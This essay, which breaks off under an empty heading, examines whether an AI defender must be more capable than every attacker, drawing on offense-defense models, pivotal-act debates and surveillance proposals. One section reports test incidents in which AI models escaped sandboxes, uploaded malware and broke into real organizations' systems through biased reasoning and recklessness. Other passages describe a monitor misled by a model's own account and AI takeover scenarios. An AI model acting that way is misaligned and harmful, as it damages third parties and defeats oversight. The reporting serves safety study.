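# Whether a civilizational defender must out-think every potential attacker

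## The claim and what would follow from it

The superiority claim is that a defender of civilization must be more capable and better informed than every potential attacker. It arises in discussions of how humanity could survive technologies that let a small group, a single person or an artificial intelligence (AI) system cause global damage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), for example, expect the spread of capable AI hackers and virologists to make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. One proposed remedy is a protective AI, and people who accept the superiority claim conclude that it would have to be the strongest system in existence. Others think a much weaker defender could be enough, because attacks take time, leave traces and often have to pass through a few bottlenecks.

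The AI researcher Ben Goertzel drew up an early design for such a protector. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) explored an "AI Nanny" that would postpone or permanently prevent the Singularity, the point at which machines far more intelligent than people begin to shape events. According to *Nanny AI*, an entry in the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong, the Nanny's parts would include a mildly superhuman general intelligence, a global surveillance network and final control of all robots. The intelligence supplies capability, meaning skill at working out what to do and doing it. The surveillance network supplies information, and the robots are resources. A defender can be "stronger" in one of these without being stronger in the others. For example, a police force with a camera on every street and mediocre analysts has plenty of information but not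 much capability.

### How much superiority, and at what

Writers disagree about how capable the defender has to be. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Goertzel discusses the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's suggestion that the safest path is to build "Friendly AI" with dramatically superhuman intelligence first. Goertzel's own Nanny needs only a modest lead over people. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, plans a "Scientist AI" that would estimate how likely another AI agent's next action is to cause harm, and would block the action if the risk were too high. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reports that Bengio thinks such a safeguard must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors. He is asking for parity with one known agent, which is a much weaker requirement than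 superiority over every attacker on Earth.

A defender might need to lead in every domain, or only in the one where an attack comes. The forum post *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* makes the usual argument for the broader requirement, which is that the whole defense fails if a hostile AI wins in any single domain that suffices for a takeover. This supports having adequate defenses in every such domain, but it does not show that one system must provide them all, and the post itself proposes separate defenses for computer networks, biology and physical infrastructure. The post also argues that parity might not be enough, because a defensive AI has to obey the law and an attacker does not.

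Some versions of the claim are about resources rather than intelligence. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of AI export controls and national cyber security, concludes that defensive AI benefits those who can access, afford and operate the most capable systems. Poorly funded organizations with old software face attackers strengthened by AI but cannot adopt the defenses it offers, so a hospital in that position may lose to an attacker no cleverer than its own staff.

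### The symmetry thesis

The most explicit argument in this area, the LessWrong post *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, makes a weaker claim than superiority. It responds to people who think humanity can stay safe by declining to build dangerous AI. The post argues that to defend indefinitely against an existential threat from misaligned AI, without itself damaging humanity's prospects, an aligned AI (one that pursues what its makers or users intend) would need broadly all the capabilities of the systems it defends against. Its test is whether the defender, given the same starting resources, could do all the damage the attacker could. The thesis concerns kinds of capability, and the defender may need a higher or lower level of each. It may also need skills the attacker can do without, as a security service has to track suspects and a terrorist does not. The author warns that the thesis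 is "not well argued for" and may be too strong as stated.

Three mechanisms support the claim. First, attackers and defenders draw on a shared world-model. A hacker and a security engineer plan different things, but both must understand programming, operating systems and networks, and how flaws arise in them. Second, both sides must search for vulnerabilities, and the defender cannot wait for attackers to reveal them when a single failure would be ruinous. Third, lopsided conflicts contain smaller contests in which both sides need the same skills. An occupying army and a guerrilla force fight very different wars, but when two squads meet, both need marksmanship and coordination.

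The thesis has firm supporters in computer security. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that defenders must master AI-driven attack in controlled settings before adversaries do, because otherwise they cannot predict which flaws attackers will use. But they would confine the offensive agents to audited test ranges and distill what those agents find into agents that can only defend. If that works, the defending system needs fewer abilities than the system that studied the attacks.

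The comments under *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* compare it with the strategy-stealing assumption, the idea that whatever a misaligned AI can do to gain power, humans with comparable AI can do too. Humans start with most of the world's resources, so copying the attacker's methods should preserve their lead. The post's author treats the two ideas as bounds. The symmetry thesis implies that the defensive AI must be at least as capable as the attacker, and the strategy-stealing assumption implies that it need not be more capable. If both were true, the superiority claim would be false, since equal capability and a majority of resources would be enough. The author doubts that either is exactly right. Copying the attacker does have limits, since releasing a second pandemic would not stop the first.

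### One hole or none

The same post describes a mechanism that works against its thesis. A defender has to ensure that no vulnerability exists, while an attacker only has to show that one does. At first sight this helps the attacker. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies the point to software, where an attacker can use any flaw that the defender has not found and fixed. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports 23 contests between AI agents, in which the defending agents patched 54.3% of vulnerabilities and the attacking agents gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. The defenders' lead was no longer statistically significant when they were held to the stricter standard of also keeping services running and preventing every intrusion.

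A defender can remove vulnerabilities without finding them. Boiling drinking water kills the germs that cause cholera and typhoid, along with others that the person boiling it has never heard of. Similarly, formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification, can rule out whole categories of software flaws, and it requires very different skills from hacking. Any general countermeasure is weak against threats outside the category it covers. Boiling does not remove lead, and a poisoner who knows that the household boils its water will choose a poison that boiling does not remove. Somebody still has to work out which categories matter, but that takes less detailed thinking than imagining every attack.

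### The offense-defense balance

Security scholars measure such contests by the offense-defense balance, which is how much an attacker must invest to succeed, relative to what the defender has invested. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, quote a standard example in which a state must spend $3 million to defeat a neighbor that has spent $1 million on defense, so the balance is 3:1. Investment can also mean capability, in which case the superiority claim implies that the balance never rises above 1:1, so an attacker as capable as the defender always has enough capability to succeed.

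One figure for the offense-defense balance is unlikely to cover all attacks. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people use the term for the extent of damage, for coercion and for efficiency, among other things, and doubts that defining a single balance is feasible or even desirable. Even within one kind of conflict, the balance can shift as both sides spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a border wall. An attacker can go around a wall that covers half the border, so a complete wall is worth much more than twice as much.

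Their model of software flaws works the same way. Suppose a system has N flaws, and each unit of effort by attacker (A) or defender (D) turns up one flaw at random until none remain. The expected number of flaws that the attacker finds and the defender misses is then

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

With ten flaws and two units of effort on each side, the attacker can expect 1.6 usable flaws. At five units each the number rises to 2.5, at eight it is back to 1.6, and at ten it is zero. Extra effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. The formula also shows that superiority does not guarantee safety, since a defender with five units still leaves an attacker with two units one usable flaw on average. Superiority is not always necessary, since a defender with ten units leaves nothing for an attacker with twenty. This second result assumes that both sides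 can see the same ten flaws. A believer in the superiority claim would reply that a more intelligent attacker sees kinds of flaws that the defender could not find with any amount of effort.

*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) reaches a less reassuring result by modeling an attacker who can target the defenses. In its model, each addition to the defender's AI gives the attacker more to degrade, so the attacker's return on investment rises relative to the defender's, and an early defensive advantage can erode. More defense still reduces the danger at any given level of attack, but by less than the wall example suggests.

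*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) analyzes when repeated testing and repair will close every hole in an AI system. Its result requires that every open attack has at least some fixed chance ε of discovery in each round, that repairs work, and that later updates do not undo them. With N possible attacks, the probability that any remains open after t rounds is then at most N(1 − ε)^t. For a thousand attacks and a 1% chance of discovery, 1,152 rounds give 99% confidence that all are closed. Ten times as many attacks would add only about 230 rounds, whereas cutting the chance of discovery to 0.1% would require ten times as many rounds. If new attacks keep becoming possible, the defender still eventually closes each one, but others may be open at any given moment.

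Intelligence affects this result through ε. A defender that could never recognize a certain kind of attack has an ε of zero for it, and the guarantee no longer holds. A defender of modest intelligence can often raise its chances by learning from attacks that it survives. It cannot learn from an attack that ends civilization, so the superiority claim is more plausible for catastrophes than for ordinary crime.

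### Anticipation, detection and response

Defense includes at least three jobs, which this report has so far treated as one. Anticipation is foreseeing the kinds of attack that could come, detection is noticing an attack under way, and response is stopping it or limiting the harm.

A burglar alarm shows how different anticipating, detecting and responding to an attack can be. A typical alarm has a magnet on the door and a switch on the frame, and it sounds a siren when the door opens at the wrong hour. It contains no information about locks or burglars, and any burglar is far more intelligent than it is. It works because even a very clever plan usually involves opening a door or a window. The installer did the anticipating earlier, when deciding where burglars might get in, and the alarm won't detect one who comes through a skylight the installer forgot. The police respond, and they need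 speed, strength and legal authority more than insight. A better alarm would make little difference if the nearest station were an hour away.

A clever burglar can still defeat the alarm by cutting its wires, learning the code from a former tenant, or setting it off night after night until the owner tires of what look like false alarms and switches it off. A simple detector is safe from a clever opponent only if the opponent cannot avoid the signal, fake it, or wear out the people who listen for it.

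The symmetry thesis applies to fewer of these tasks than it seems to. The shared world-model and the search for vulnerabilities mostly concern anticipation, and the even contests concern response. None of these mechanisms shows that a defender needs the attacker's abilities to detect an attack. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) relies on that gap when it calls for purpose-built defensive AI instead of ever more capable general models. This defensive AI would work like an immune system, spotting abnormal behavior and containing it.

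A defender's response to an attack can fail for reasons that no amount of intelligence would fix. *Small models, big threats* (2026) points out that public institutions might have far more computing power than an attacker and still lose, because designing and releasing a bioweapon may be much easier than making a vaccine and getting it to a whole population. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that even a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed by a somewhat weaker model.

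### What hangs on the answer

If the superiority claim holds, the defender is the most dangerous system to get wrong. It could do at least as much damage as the worst attacker, and nothing else would be strong enough to stop it. In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Alexey Turchin objects to Goertzel's plan on these grounds, because the Nanny is itself superintelligent and therefore hard to control. Turchin would rather have a worldwide surveillance state run by narrow AI. Without general intelligence, the system would pose less risk of escaping control, but people would live under total surveillance.

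Suppose engineers worry that the defender's goals are subtly wrong, so they build a second AI as a guard to restrain it. The defender now counts as a potential attacker, so by the superiority claim the guard must be more capable than the defender. The guard is then a potential attacker too, and needs a stronger guard of its own. However long this series gets, its strongest system has no guard, so someone who accepts the claim must trust at least one AI without any check. That trust might need to last only as long as it takes the AI to carry out what Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act, a single large act that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world.

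The regress is also a problem for people who accept the claim but expect human supervisors to control the defender, because they already believe that the weaker can guard the stronger in at least one case. They may have a good reason, since supervisors can test a system before release, read its records and cut its power. But those are advantages of information and resources, and if they can make up for lower capability in that case, they might also do so against other attackers. Two equally capable AIs could also avoid the regress by watching each other, provided that they do not share a flaw or cooperate against their makers.

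If the claim is false, defenders can be narrow, weak and numerous. A detector that only screens DNA orders is passively safe, meaning too weak to do great harm even if its goals are wrong, and different countries can run their own. Having more defenders helps only if they fail in different ways. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) shows in a model of financial markets that AI monitors built on the same foundation model share a blind spot, so adding more copies may not catch what one misses. It recommends building monitors on different models and prioritizing spending on prevention over detection and response where a failure would be irreversible.

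## Stopping every rival AI project

A pivotal act would prevent anyone from building new attackers, so a defender would not have to keep beating them forever. The best-known case for attempting one is Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), which lists 43 reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking, will kill everyone. In points 4 to 9, which concern rival AI projects, Yudkowsky concludes that no AI weak enough to be safe could stop them all, so humanity would have to rely for protection on an AI that could also destroy it.

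Yudkowsky's position differs from the superiority claim in that his defender would act while few or no rivals had AGI, so its opponents would mostly be people with ordinary tools. It would have to outdo governments and companies, but it might never face an equally capable AI.

### The argument, step by step

The six points amount to roughly this:

1. The chips and knowledge for building AGI are spreading. Two years after one actor can build an AI that could destroy the world, five others will be able to, and sooner or later somebody will do it.
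2. Building a weak and harmless AI does not stop those other actors.
3. Somebody must therefore carry out a pivotal act that stops them all, while few actors have AGI.
4. People cannot do this today, because their opponents would resist and are about as capable as they are.
5. An AI that could do it would have to work out things that people cannot.
6. An AI with abilities of that kind could also use them for purposes its makers never intended.
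7. Such an AI would therefore be able to kill everyone, and only its design would keep it from doing so.

Yudkowsky infers that there are no "weak pivotal acts". Such an act would have to be something that a passively safe AI could do, that people could not already do without AI, and that would prevent anyone else's AGI from destroying the world a year later. A sponge is passively safe, he says, but making one does not stop another company from destroying the world. He illustrates how abilities carry over from one task to another with the example of a program that can drive a red car and so can also drive a blue one. He compares an AI performing a pivotal act to the core of a nuclear reactor, which engineers must actively keep from melting down.

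Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", the graphics processing units on which companies train and run AI. He does not recommend this. He pictures microscopic machines finding and destroying every GPU on Earth, and thinks an AI directing them would be needlessly hard to align. He uses the example to estimate roughly how powerful an AI would have to be to stop all its rivals, and calls it a mild overestimate. He also uses it to test proposed safety methods, by asking whether they would still work on an AI that could burn every GPU. He expects the public to find any effective act outrageous, so he chose one he could truthfully say he did not advocate.

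Destroying a GPU takes only a hammer, but destroying all of them would require finding them, getting past their owners, and finishing before the owners could hide them or strike back. That takes information, speed, and either force or legal authority. Microscopic machines would meet these requirements, but inventing them would take superhuman engineering. A coalition of governments that controlled the chip factories and data centers could do much of the same job with inspectors and court orders. The task "burn all GPUs" therefore measures how much intelligence an actor needs if it has no authority over anyone else.

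### Whether someone must stop them all

Yudkowsky accepts that powerful actors could delay the danger by agreeing not to build AGI. He thinks the delay would eventually end unless progress in both chips and software stopped completely worldwide, because smaller and smaller actors could build AGI with less and less computing power. A treaty that monitors chips would have to account for software that needs fewer of them each year.

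Eight members of the alignment team at the AI company DeepMind went through Yudkowsky's list in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022). They were divided over whether the world could cooperate to avoid AGI. One thought that cooperation among Western AI companies might be enough to end the period of greatest danger, or at least to gain time. The need for a pivotal act was among the points they disagreed with most. They accepted that the period of danger has to end, but did not think that a few actors had to end it by a sudden action. One respondent thought that, contrary to Yudkowsky's view, the defenders are the majority, because only a small group wants to build extremely ambitious AI and most of the world would prefer more limited systems.

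The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano rejects the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argues that aligned AI can lower the risk in many smaller ways. It can speed up alignment research, demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and use up the "free energy", or readily available resources, that an unaligned AI would need to grow explosively. For example, if aligned AIs have already secured most poorly protected computers, an unaligned AI that appears later will find fewer to seize. Christiano also doubts that an AI able to overpower humanity would appear in a world otherwise like today's, because somewhat weaker AIs would already have transformed research and development.

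These measures leave rival projects running but make the world more likely to survive them. That is enough only if defense can keep up with attack. Securing most computers would help little if a single hostile AI could release a pathogen that kills everyone before a vaccine arrives. The claim that someone must stop every rival therefore assumes an offense-defense balance in which one rival left running is likely to be fatal.

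### A lack of intelligence or a lack of will

A man locked out of a house might say he can't get in because he does not know how to pick the lock. He might also say it if he knows how, but the owner has refused him entry, or the job would take an hour and the police are two minutes away. He needs to be cleverer only in the first case.

Yudkowsky reasons that because people cannot stop rival AI projects today, stopping them requires an AI that can work out what people cannot. This follows if people lack the skill, but governments already know how to close a data center. They lack a law requiring them to do so and agreement from other states to do the same. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* reaches a similar conclusion about AI projects that have not yet deployed a dangerous system. Governments can block such projects now if they have political support, but without it nobody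 can block them legally, even with a powerful aligned AI.

Yudkowsky could reply that intelligence can also solve the problem of opposition from equally capable people. A sufficiently capable AI might persuade the opponents or build a weapon they could not defend against. That is true, so intelligence can substitute for authority. An inventor with a large enough technical lead would need nobody's consent. At the other extreme, a world government could stop rival projects without inventing anything new. Most realistic plans fall between these extremes, and the more authority a defender has, the less capability it needs.

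Christiano argues that an AI company with enough force to restrict the world's computers could also dictate a new world order, and that existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how strongly governments would respond. Stopping rival projects through ordinary politics would be unusual by historical standards, but Christiano gives it much better odds than Yudkowsky gives human survival by any route. He agrees, though, that getting everyone to refrain from building powerful AI would require a kind of international coordination that has often failed even when the stakes were obvious, and the response to COVID lowered his confidence that humanity would rise to the challenge.

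So "we can't do it now" mainly describes a lack of political will. People who believe that the will cannot develop in time see superior intelligence as a fallback. The DeepMind researchers raised the same key question when they asked whether global cooperation is so difficult that an AGI would have to deploy powerful new technology to make it work.

### Whether a useful AI could be passively safe

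The DeepMind researchers largely accepted that an AI's abilities spread beyond the task developers want them for. They were more divided about weak pivotal acts. Several agreed that none exist if the term means a single, decisive action that changes the whole situation. One disagreed, arguing that there might be engineering solutions that do not require an AI with broad abilities to act in the world. Others thought that narrow AI could help people cooperate, and that this might allow them to end the period of danger without ever running an AI that could kill everyone.

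If a group of governments agreed to close unlicensed data centers, even a quite weak AI could help by picking out likely sites from satellite photographs and electricity records, because the governments would supply the authority and the inspectors. Yudkowsky would probably not count this as a weak pivotal act, since the governments could nearly have done the job without AI. His definition excludes anything that people are able to do but have so far chosen not to do. The claim that no weak pivotal act exists may therefore be correct even if weak AI could help a coalition that has decided to act.

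The argument is more convincing when the defender has no such coalition. An AI that had to disable every rival project against the wishes of the owners and their governments would need to plan secretly, break into well-protected systems and anticipate retaliation. An AI with those abilities would probably be dangerous if its goals were wrong.

### Many institutions instead of one

The AI researcher Andrew Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that no weak pivotal act exists, but takes this as a reason not to seek a pivotal act at all. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) argues that merely intending one is dangerous. If a company plans to destroy its competitors' chips, the competitors will fear that it might destroy the world by mistake, and will hurry to carry out pivotal acts of their own. The company would also have to hire people who are willing to violate property rights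 and national borders, and its chief executive would have reason to worry that one of them might steal the AI and use it to pursue their own idea of the greater good.

Critch still wants the world to change course, and calls such a change a pivotal outcome. A pivotal process reaches this outcome through many institutions, none of which carries out a pivotal act. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can shut down equipment that seems to be running rogue AI by damaging its electronics with electromagnetic pulses. One company might design the devices, and several states might install them in their own territories. Critch argues that this would be safer than a single act because the change would come piece by piece, and easier because it would cause less alarm. He assumes for the sake of argument that the immune system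 would be enough, and does not predict that humanity will manage the coordination.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the plan sounds less frightening than burning GPUs only because it is vague. He asked who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about such things. He argued that nobody could judge whether Critch's plan was less scary until Critch made it more specific.

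Some country will probably refuse to join a pivotal process, and the others will then have to leave it alone or force it to join. This is a good objection to the idea that such a process could avoid coercion. But police and armies use force every day without being cleverer than the people they confront. If Yudkowsky is right about what the immune system would involve, it needs a great deal of force and political authority, but he has not shown that it needs a superhuman mind.

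Detection is a harder problem for Critch's plan. Another commenter argued that software able to recognize rogue AI would have to be complicated, take in large amounts of outside data and receive regular updates, so a superhuman hacker could probably break into it. The hacker might only need to keep the alarm silent long enough to disable or avoid the pulse devices. A reader with experience of secure hardware answered that engineers can make machines practically impossible to hack by giving them fixed code, very few inputs and several computers that check one another. This would help protect the switch that fires a pulse, but it would not help much with deciding when to fire. The same reader asked what signs would distinguish a rogue AI from an ordinary criminal or a foreign intelligence agency. A false positive might mean attacking another country's computers.

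A company that gives up drastic action lowers only the risk that it will cause a disaster itself. If a less careful competitor is a year away from building dangerous AI and the pivotal process takes ten years, the world may be no safer.

### A defender that obeys the law

*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* explains that the law would limit a defensive AI, because it would normally belong to someone whom a court could hold responsible for its actions. A lawful defender couldn't copy itself onto any computer it hacked, pay people with stolen money or manipulate others into helping, as a hostile AI could. If it broke the law, the public might turn against it, and the more powerful it was, the stronger the reaction would be. In an extreme case, the defender would have to take over the world just to keep operating slightly outside the law. Legislators could give it wider powers,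 but those powers might endanger the public.

The law also gives defenders some advantages, such as money, staff, public credibility and cooperation from the authorities. How much they can do depends on their legal role, which might be like that of a private security company, a police force, an army, a security service or even a sovereign. A private company could remove a hostile AI from a computer if the owner agreed. A police AI might be able to act without the owner's consent, but perhaps only within its jurisdiction and only when the hostile AI was breaking the law. If an AI could take over legally, for example by buying companies and winning contracts, a lawful defender would never have grounds to stop it.

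More intelligence would do little to remove these limits, just as a brilliant detective still needs a warrant to search a house. A smarter defender might find more ways to succeed within the rules, but a legislature could often achieve as much by changing a rule.

According to the post, early attackers might be fairly weak, because an AI that expects its developers to replace it within months may have to attack as soon as it has any chance of winning, instead of waiting until it is sure. Such an AI might be superhuman at hacking, roughly human at long-term planning, and weaker overall than the society it attacks. A defender would not need to be the most capable system to stop it.

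The post argues, however, that losing a single domain can be fatal, which it calls the single domain theorem. The theorem is true by definition, since it covers only domains in which one win is enough for a takeover, so its importance depends on how many such domains exist. In the post's own example, an AI escapes from training, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to do so again. A defender could stop this plan at the escape, the persuasion or the control of the weapon. Even a guard who knew nothing about AI could prevent it by keeping the weapon off the network. A pathogen that spreads before anyone notices it would be a better example, since it might leave only one chance to intervene.

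### Aligned AIs in many hands

Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, argues that catastrophe could follow even if engineers solve alignment and every AI reliably follows its owner's orders. If AI improves fairly slowly, the first group to control an AGI will not be able to stop its rivals by melting every GPU with microscopic machines. It would have to sabotage rival projects and then monitor the world for new ones, and this might fail or start a nuclear war. If the group holds back, more and more people will acquire AGIs that can improve themselves. One of these people may eventually order an AGI to hide, build factories that copy themselves, and keep improving until it can take over.

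Herd compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others although all would do better by cooperating. When people play repeatedly, they can punish a betrayal in the next round, but in Herd's version the first player to attack probably wins for good. The danger also grows with the number of AI owners. If each owner has an independent 1% chance of ordering an attack in a given year, the chance of a year without an attack is 91% with nine owners and 37% with a hundred. Herd adds that the worst owner is likely to attack first, because decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction.

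This is a difficult case for the idea that equal capability and a majority of resources are enough. The defenders may have AGIs as good as the attacker's, and far more money and computing power. They lose because the attacker works in secret and strikes first. More intelligence might help them find a hidden factory, but so would better information. One remedy Herd considers is universal surveillance by a loose coalition of AGIs and their owners, perhaps with encryption to protect privacy.

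A commenter objected that if the first attack wins, a pivotal act must be feasible, since the attack would itself be one, and that if a pivotal act is too hard, the attacker cannot stop others from building new AIs and displacing it. Herd replied that an attack can succeed and still be terribly destructive, so only a ruthless owner would attempt it. This answers the objection but shifts the main problem from capability to character and timing. After the discussion, Herd thought humanity might survive with a handful of AGIs under different governments, though not indefinitely. He hoped the first governments or companies to control AGI would see the danger, declare a moratorium, and share the benefits widely enough for others to accept it.

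The physicist Michael Nielsen has a similar worry, arguing in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that the basic danger is the power superhuman AI gives to whoever has it, more than AI that escapes control. Byrnes argued in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) that good AGIs would often fail to stop bad ones, partly because offense has the advantage, people would be reluctant to trust a good AGI, and its resources would be limited. More intelligence would not in itself give a defender more resources, and it could make people trust the defender less.

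### Models that entered real systems during tests

Two disclosures in July 2026 gave some evidence about what happens when developers set strong AI models to attack computers. On July 21, OpenAI reported that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during tests.

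In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth case and revised the company's explanation. In each case, a model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. Each model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its released products.

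The models behaved differently once they were online. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model decided it was inside a replica of the entire internet, broke into outside accounts, and stopped when it realized they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

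In July, Anthropic thought the models attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. It later judged the models more harshly, finding biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the record and made it clearer that the systems were real, the model became more likely to mention possible harm but largely kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued in most reruns. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between models and no goals beyond the assigned task. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

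The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the incidents as a problem with the supply of tests, since the same outside partner had built all four tests. A proper barrier would have prevented them. But that explanation does not cover a separate case in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions there.

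These incidents support Yudkowsky's comparison with a reactor core. The models were capable enough to do real damage, and when the barrier around them failed, only their own judgment could prevent it. A pivotal act would require much better judgment, because the AI would have to attack some real computers while sparing others. An AI that mistakes a company for its target because of a name might disable a hospital's computers along with a rival laboratory's.

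The evidence does not show that such failures are unavoidable. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is unclear how they would behave in the real world. But a 30% failure rate would be far too high for an act that nobody could repeat or undo.

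Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the earlier behavior. Its new live monitors caught it reliably, and the classifiers it uses to block cyberattacks in one of its released models would have stopped all three incidents it studied closely. Another monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A persuasive model can more easily mislead a monitor that relies on the model's own account than one that checks its actions.

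## Watching every person

Anthropic's monitors check the actions of AI models, but if a new technology let any one person kill millions, a defender might have to check the actions of everyone on Earth. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes a system that would do this with cameras, software that recognizes what people are doing, and police officers. None of these has to be cleverer than the people they watch. The system would have far more information than any attacker, so it is a good test of how much information can achieve without superior intelligence.

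### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent things.

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have persuaded many colleagues to keep quiet without telling them the secret. A government could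 have closed its physics departments and confiscated glass and batteries, but foreign scientists would have made the same discovery and some of the materials would have remained, so eventually hundreds of people who had never met might each have destroyed a city.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, people have a wide range of motives, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone opposes, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. He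 regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The danger comes partly from the apocalyptic residual, Bostrom's term for the few people who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is in this group and cannot be deterred. This is a guess, although he points out that Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons. How many such people a civilization can survive depends on the technology. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably escape. If the same team could in that time make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom expects civilization would probably last only a few years.

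Making people less destructive would help only a little. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk by 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether a future technology would let one person kill a million people, a billion or everyone, so he treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers makes a difference only if the number needed for devastation lies between the old total and the new one. That range covers about 0.3 of a power of ten, so if the uncertainty spans three to six powers of ten, the chance that halving makes a difference is between 5% and 10%.

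Bostrom also finds other defenses too limited. The threat of punishment does not deter people who are willing to die. Controls on materials work when an attack needs something rare, but not when it needs only common items like glass and batteries. He concludes that general protection against such attackers requires a state that can intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack. Surveillance would do much less to stop a government from launching a nuclear first strike, because that government would control the surveillance. For that problem, Bostrom looks to a global authority strong enough to restrain states.

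### How the High-tech Panopticon works

Bostrom calls his example of such a system the High-tech Panopticon, after a design for a prison in which a guard could see into every cell. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag would continuously send encrypted video and sound to remote computers, where AI would classify the wearer's activities, hand movements and surroundings. If the AI detected something suspicious, it would pass the recording to a monitoring station, where a human "freedom officer" would review it.

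The officer could use the tag to ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view. The officer could also send an inspector, a drone or a police rapid response unit, and the police might arrest a person who ignored repeated warnings. People could take off their tags only in places with adequate sensors of their own, including most buildings and vehicles. Software would blur intimate body parts and could hide faces until an investigation needed them. AI and human supervisors would watch for abuse by the officers.

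Bostrom deliberately chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the other ways rulers could use the system. He describes what a defense against these attacks would require, but does not judge whether, overall, anyone should build it.

The AI in this system only has to distinguish bomb-making from cooking. It does not have to design weapons or outwit anyone in an argument. Officers make the judgments, and police use force when it is needed. Bostrom thinks a state that made full use of 2019 technology could already stop many attacks of this kind, but he cites no trial of a detector to support this.

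Encryption is a good example of how information can replace intelligence. Even the best mathematicians may be unable to read a well-encrypted message without the key. Bostrom points out that the Panopticon would not need to break the code, because the camera around the sender's neck would record the message as the sender typed it.

Bostrom says the feasibility of such surveillance depends on how long the attack takes, how observable it is, and whether anyone can distinguish it from behavior that should remain legal. The system would have hundreds of days to notice a plot that occupies five people for a year, but if one person can assemble a bomb in an afternoon, the police have to arrive within a few hours. Assembling the glass-and-battery bomb would be easy to see, but might look like repairing a lamp. Much of the work in a biology laboratory also looks the same whether the scientist is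 making a vaccine or a weapon.

A more intelligent classifier could pick up subtler differences, but not ones missing from the recording. If two people do exactly the same things until the last ten minutes, the system has ten minutes to act, however clever it is. The alternative is to forbid the earlier steps for everyone, which would give the police more time but might end vaccine research.

### Whether the world could afford it

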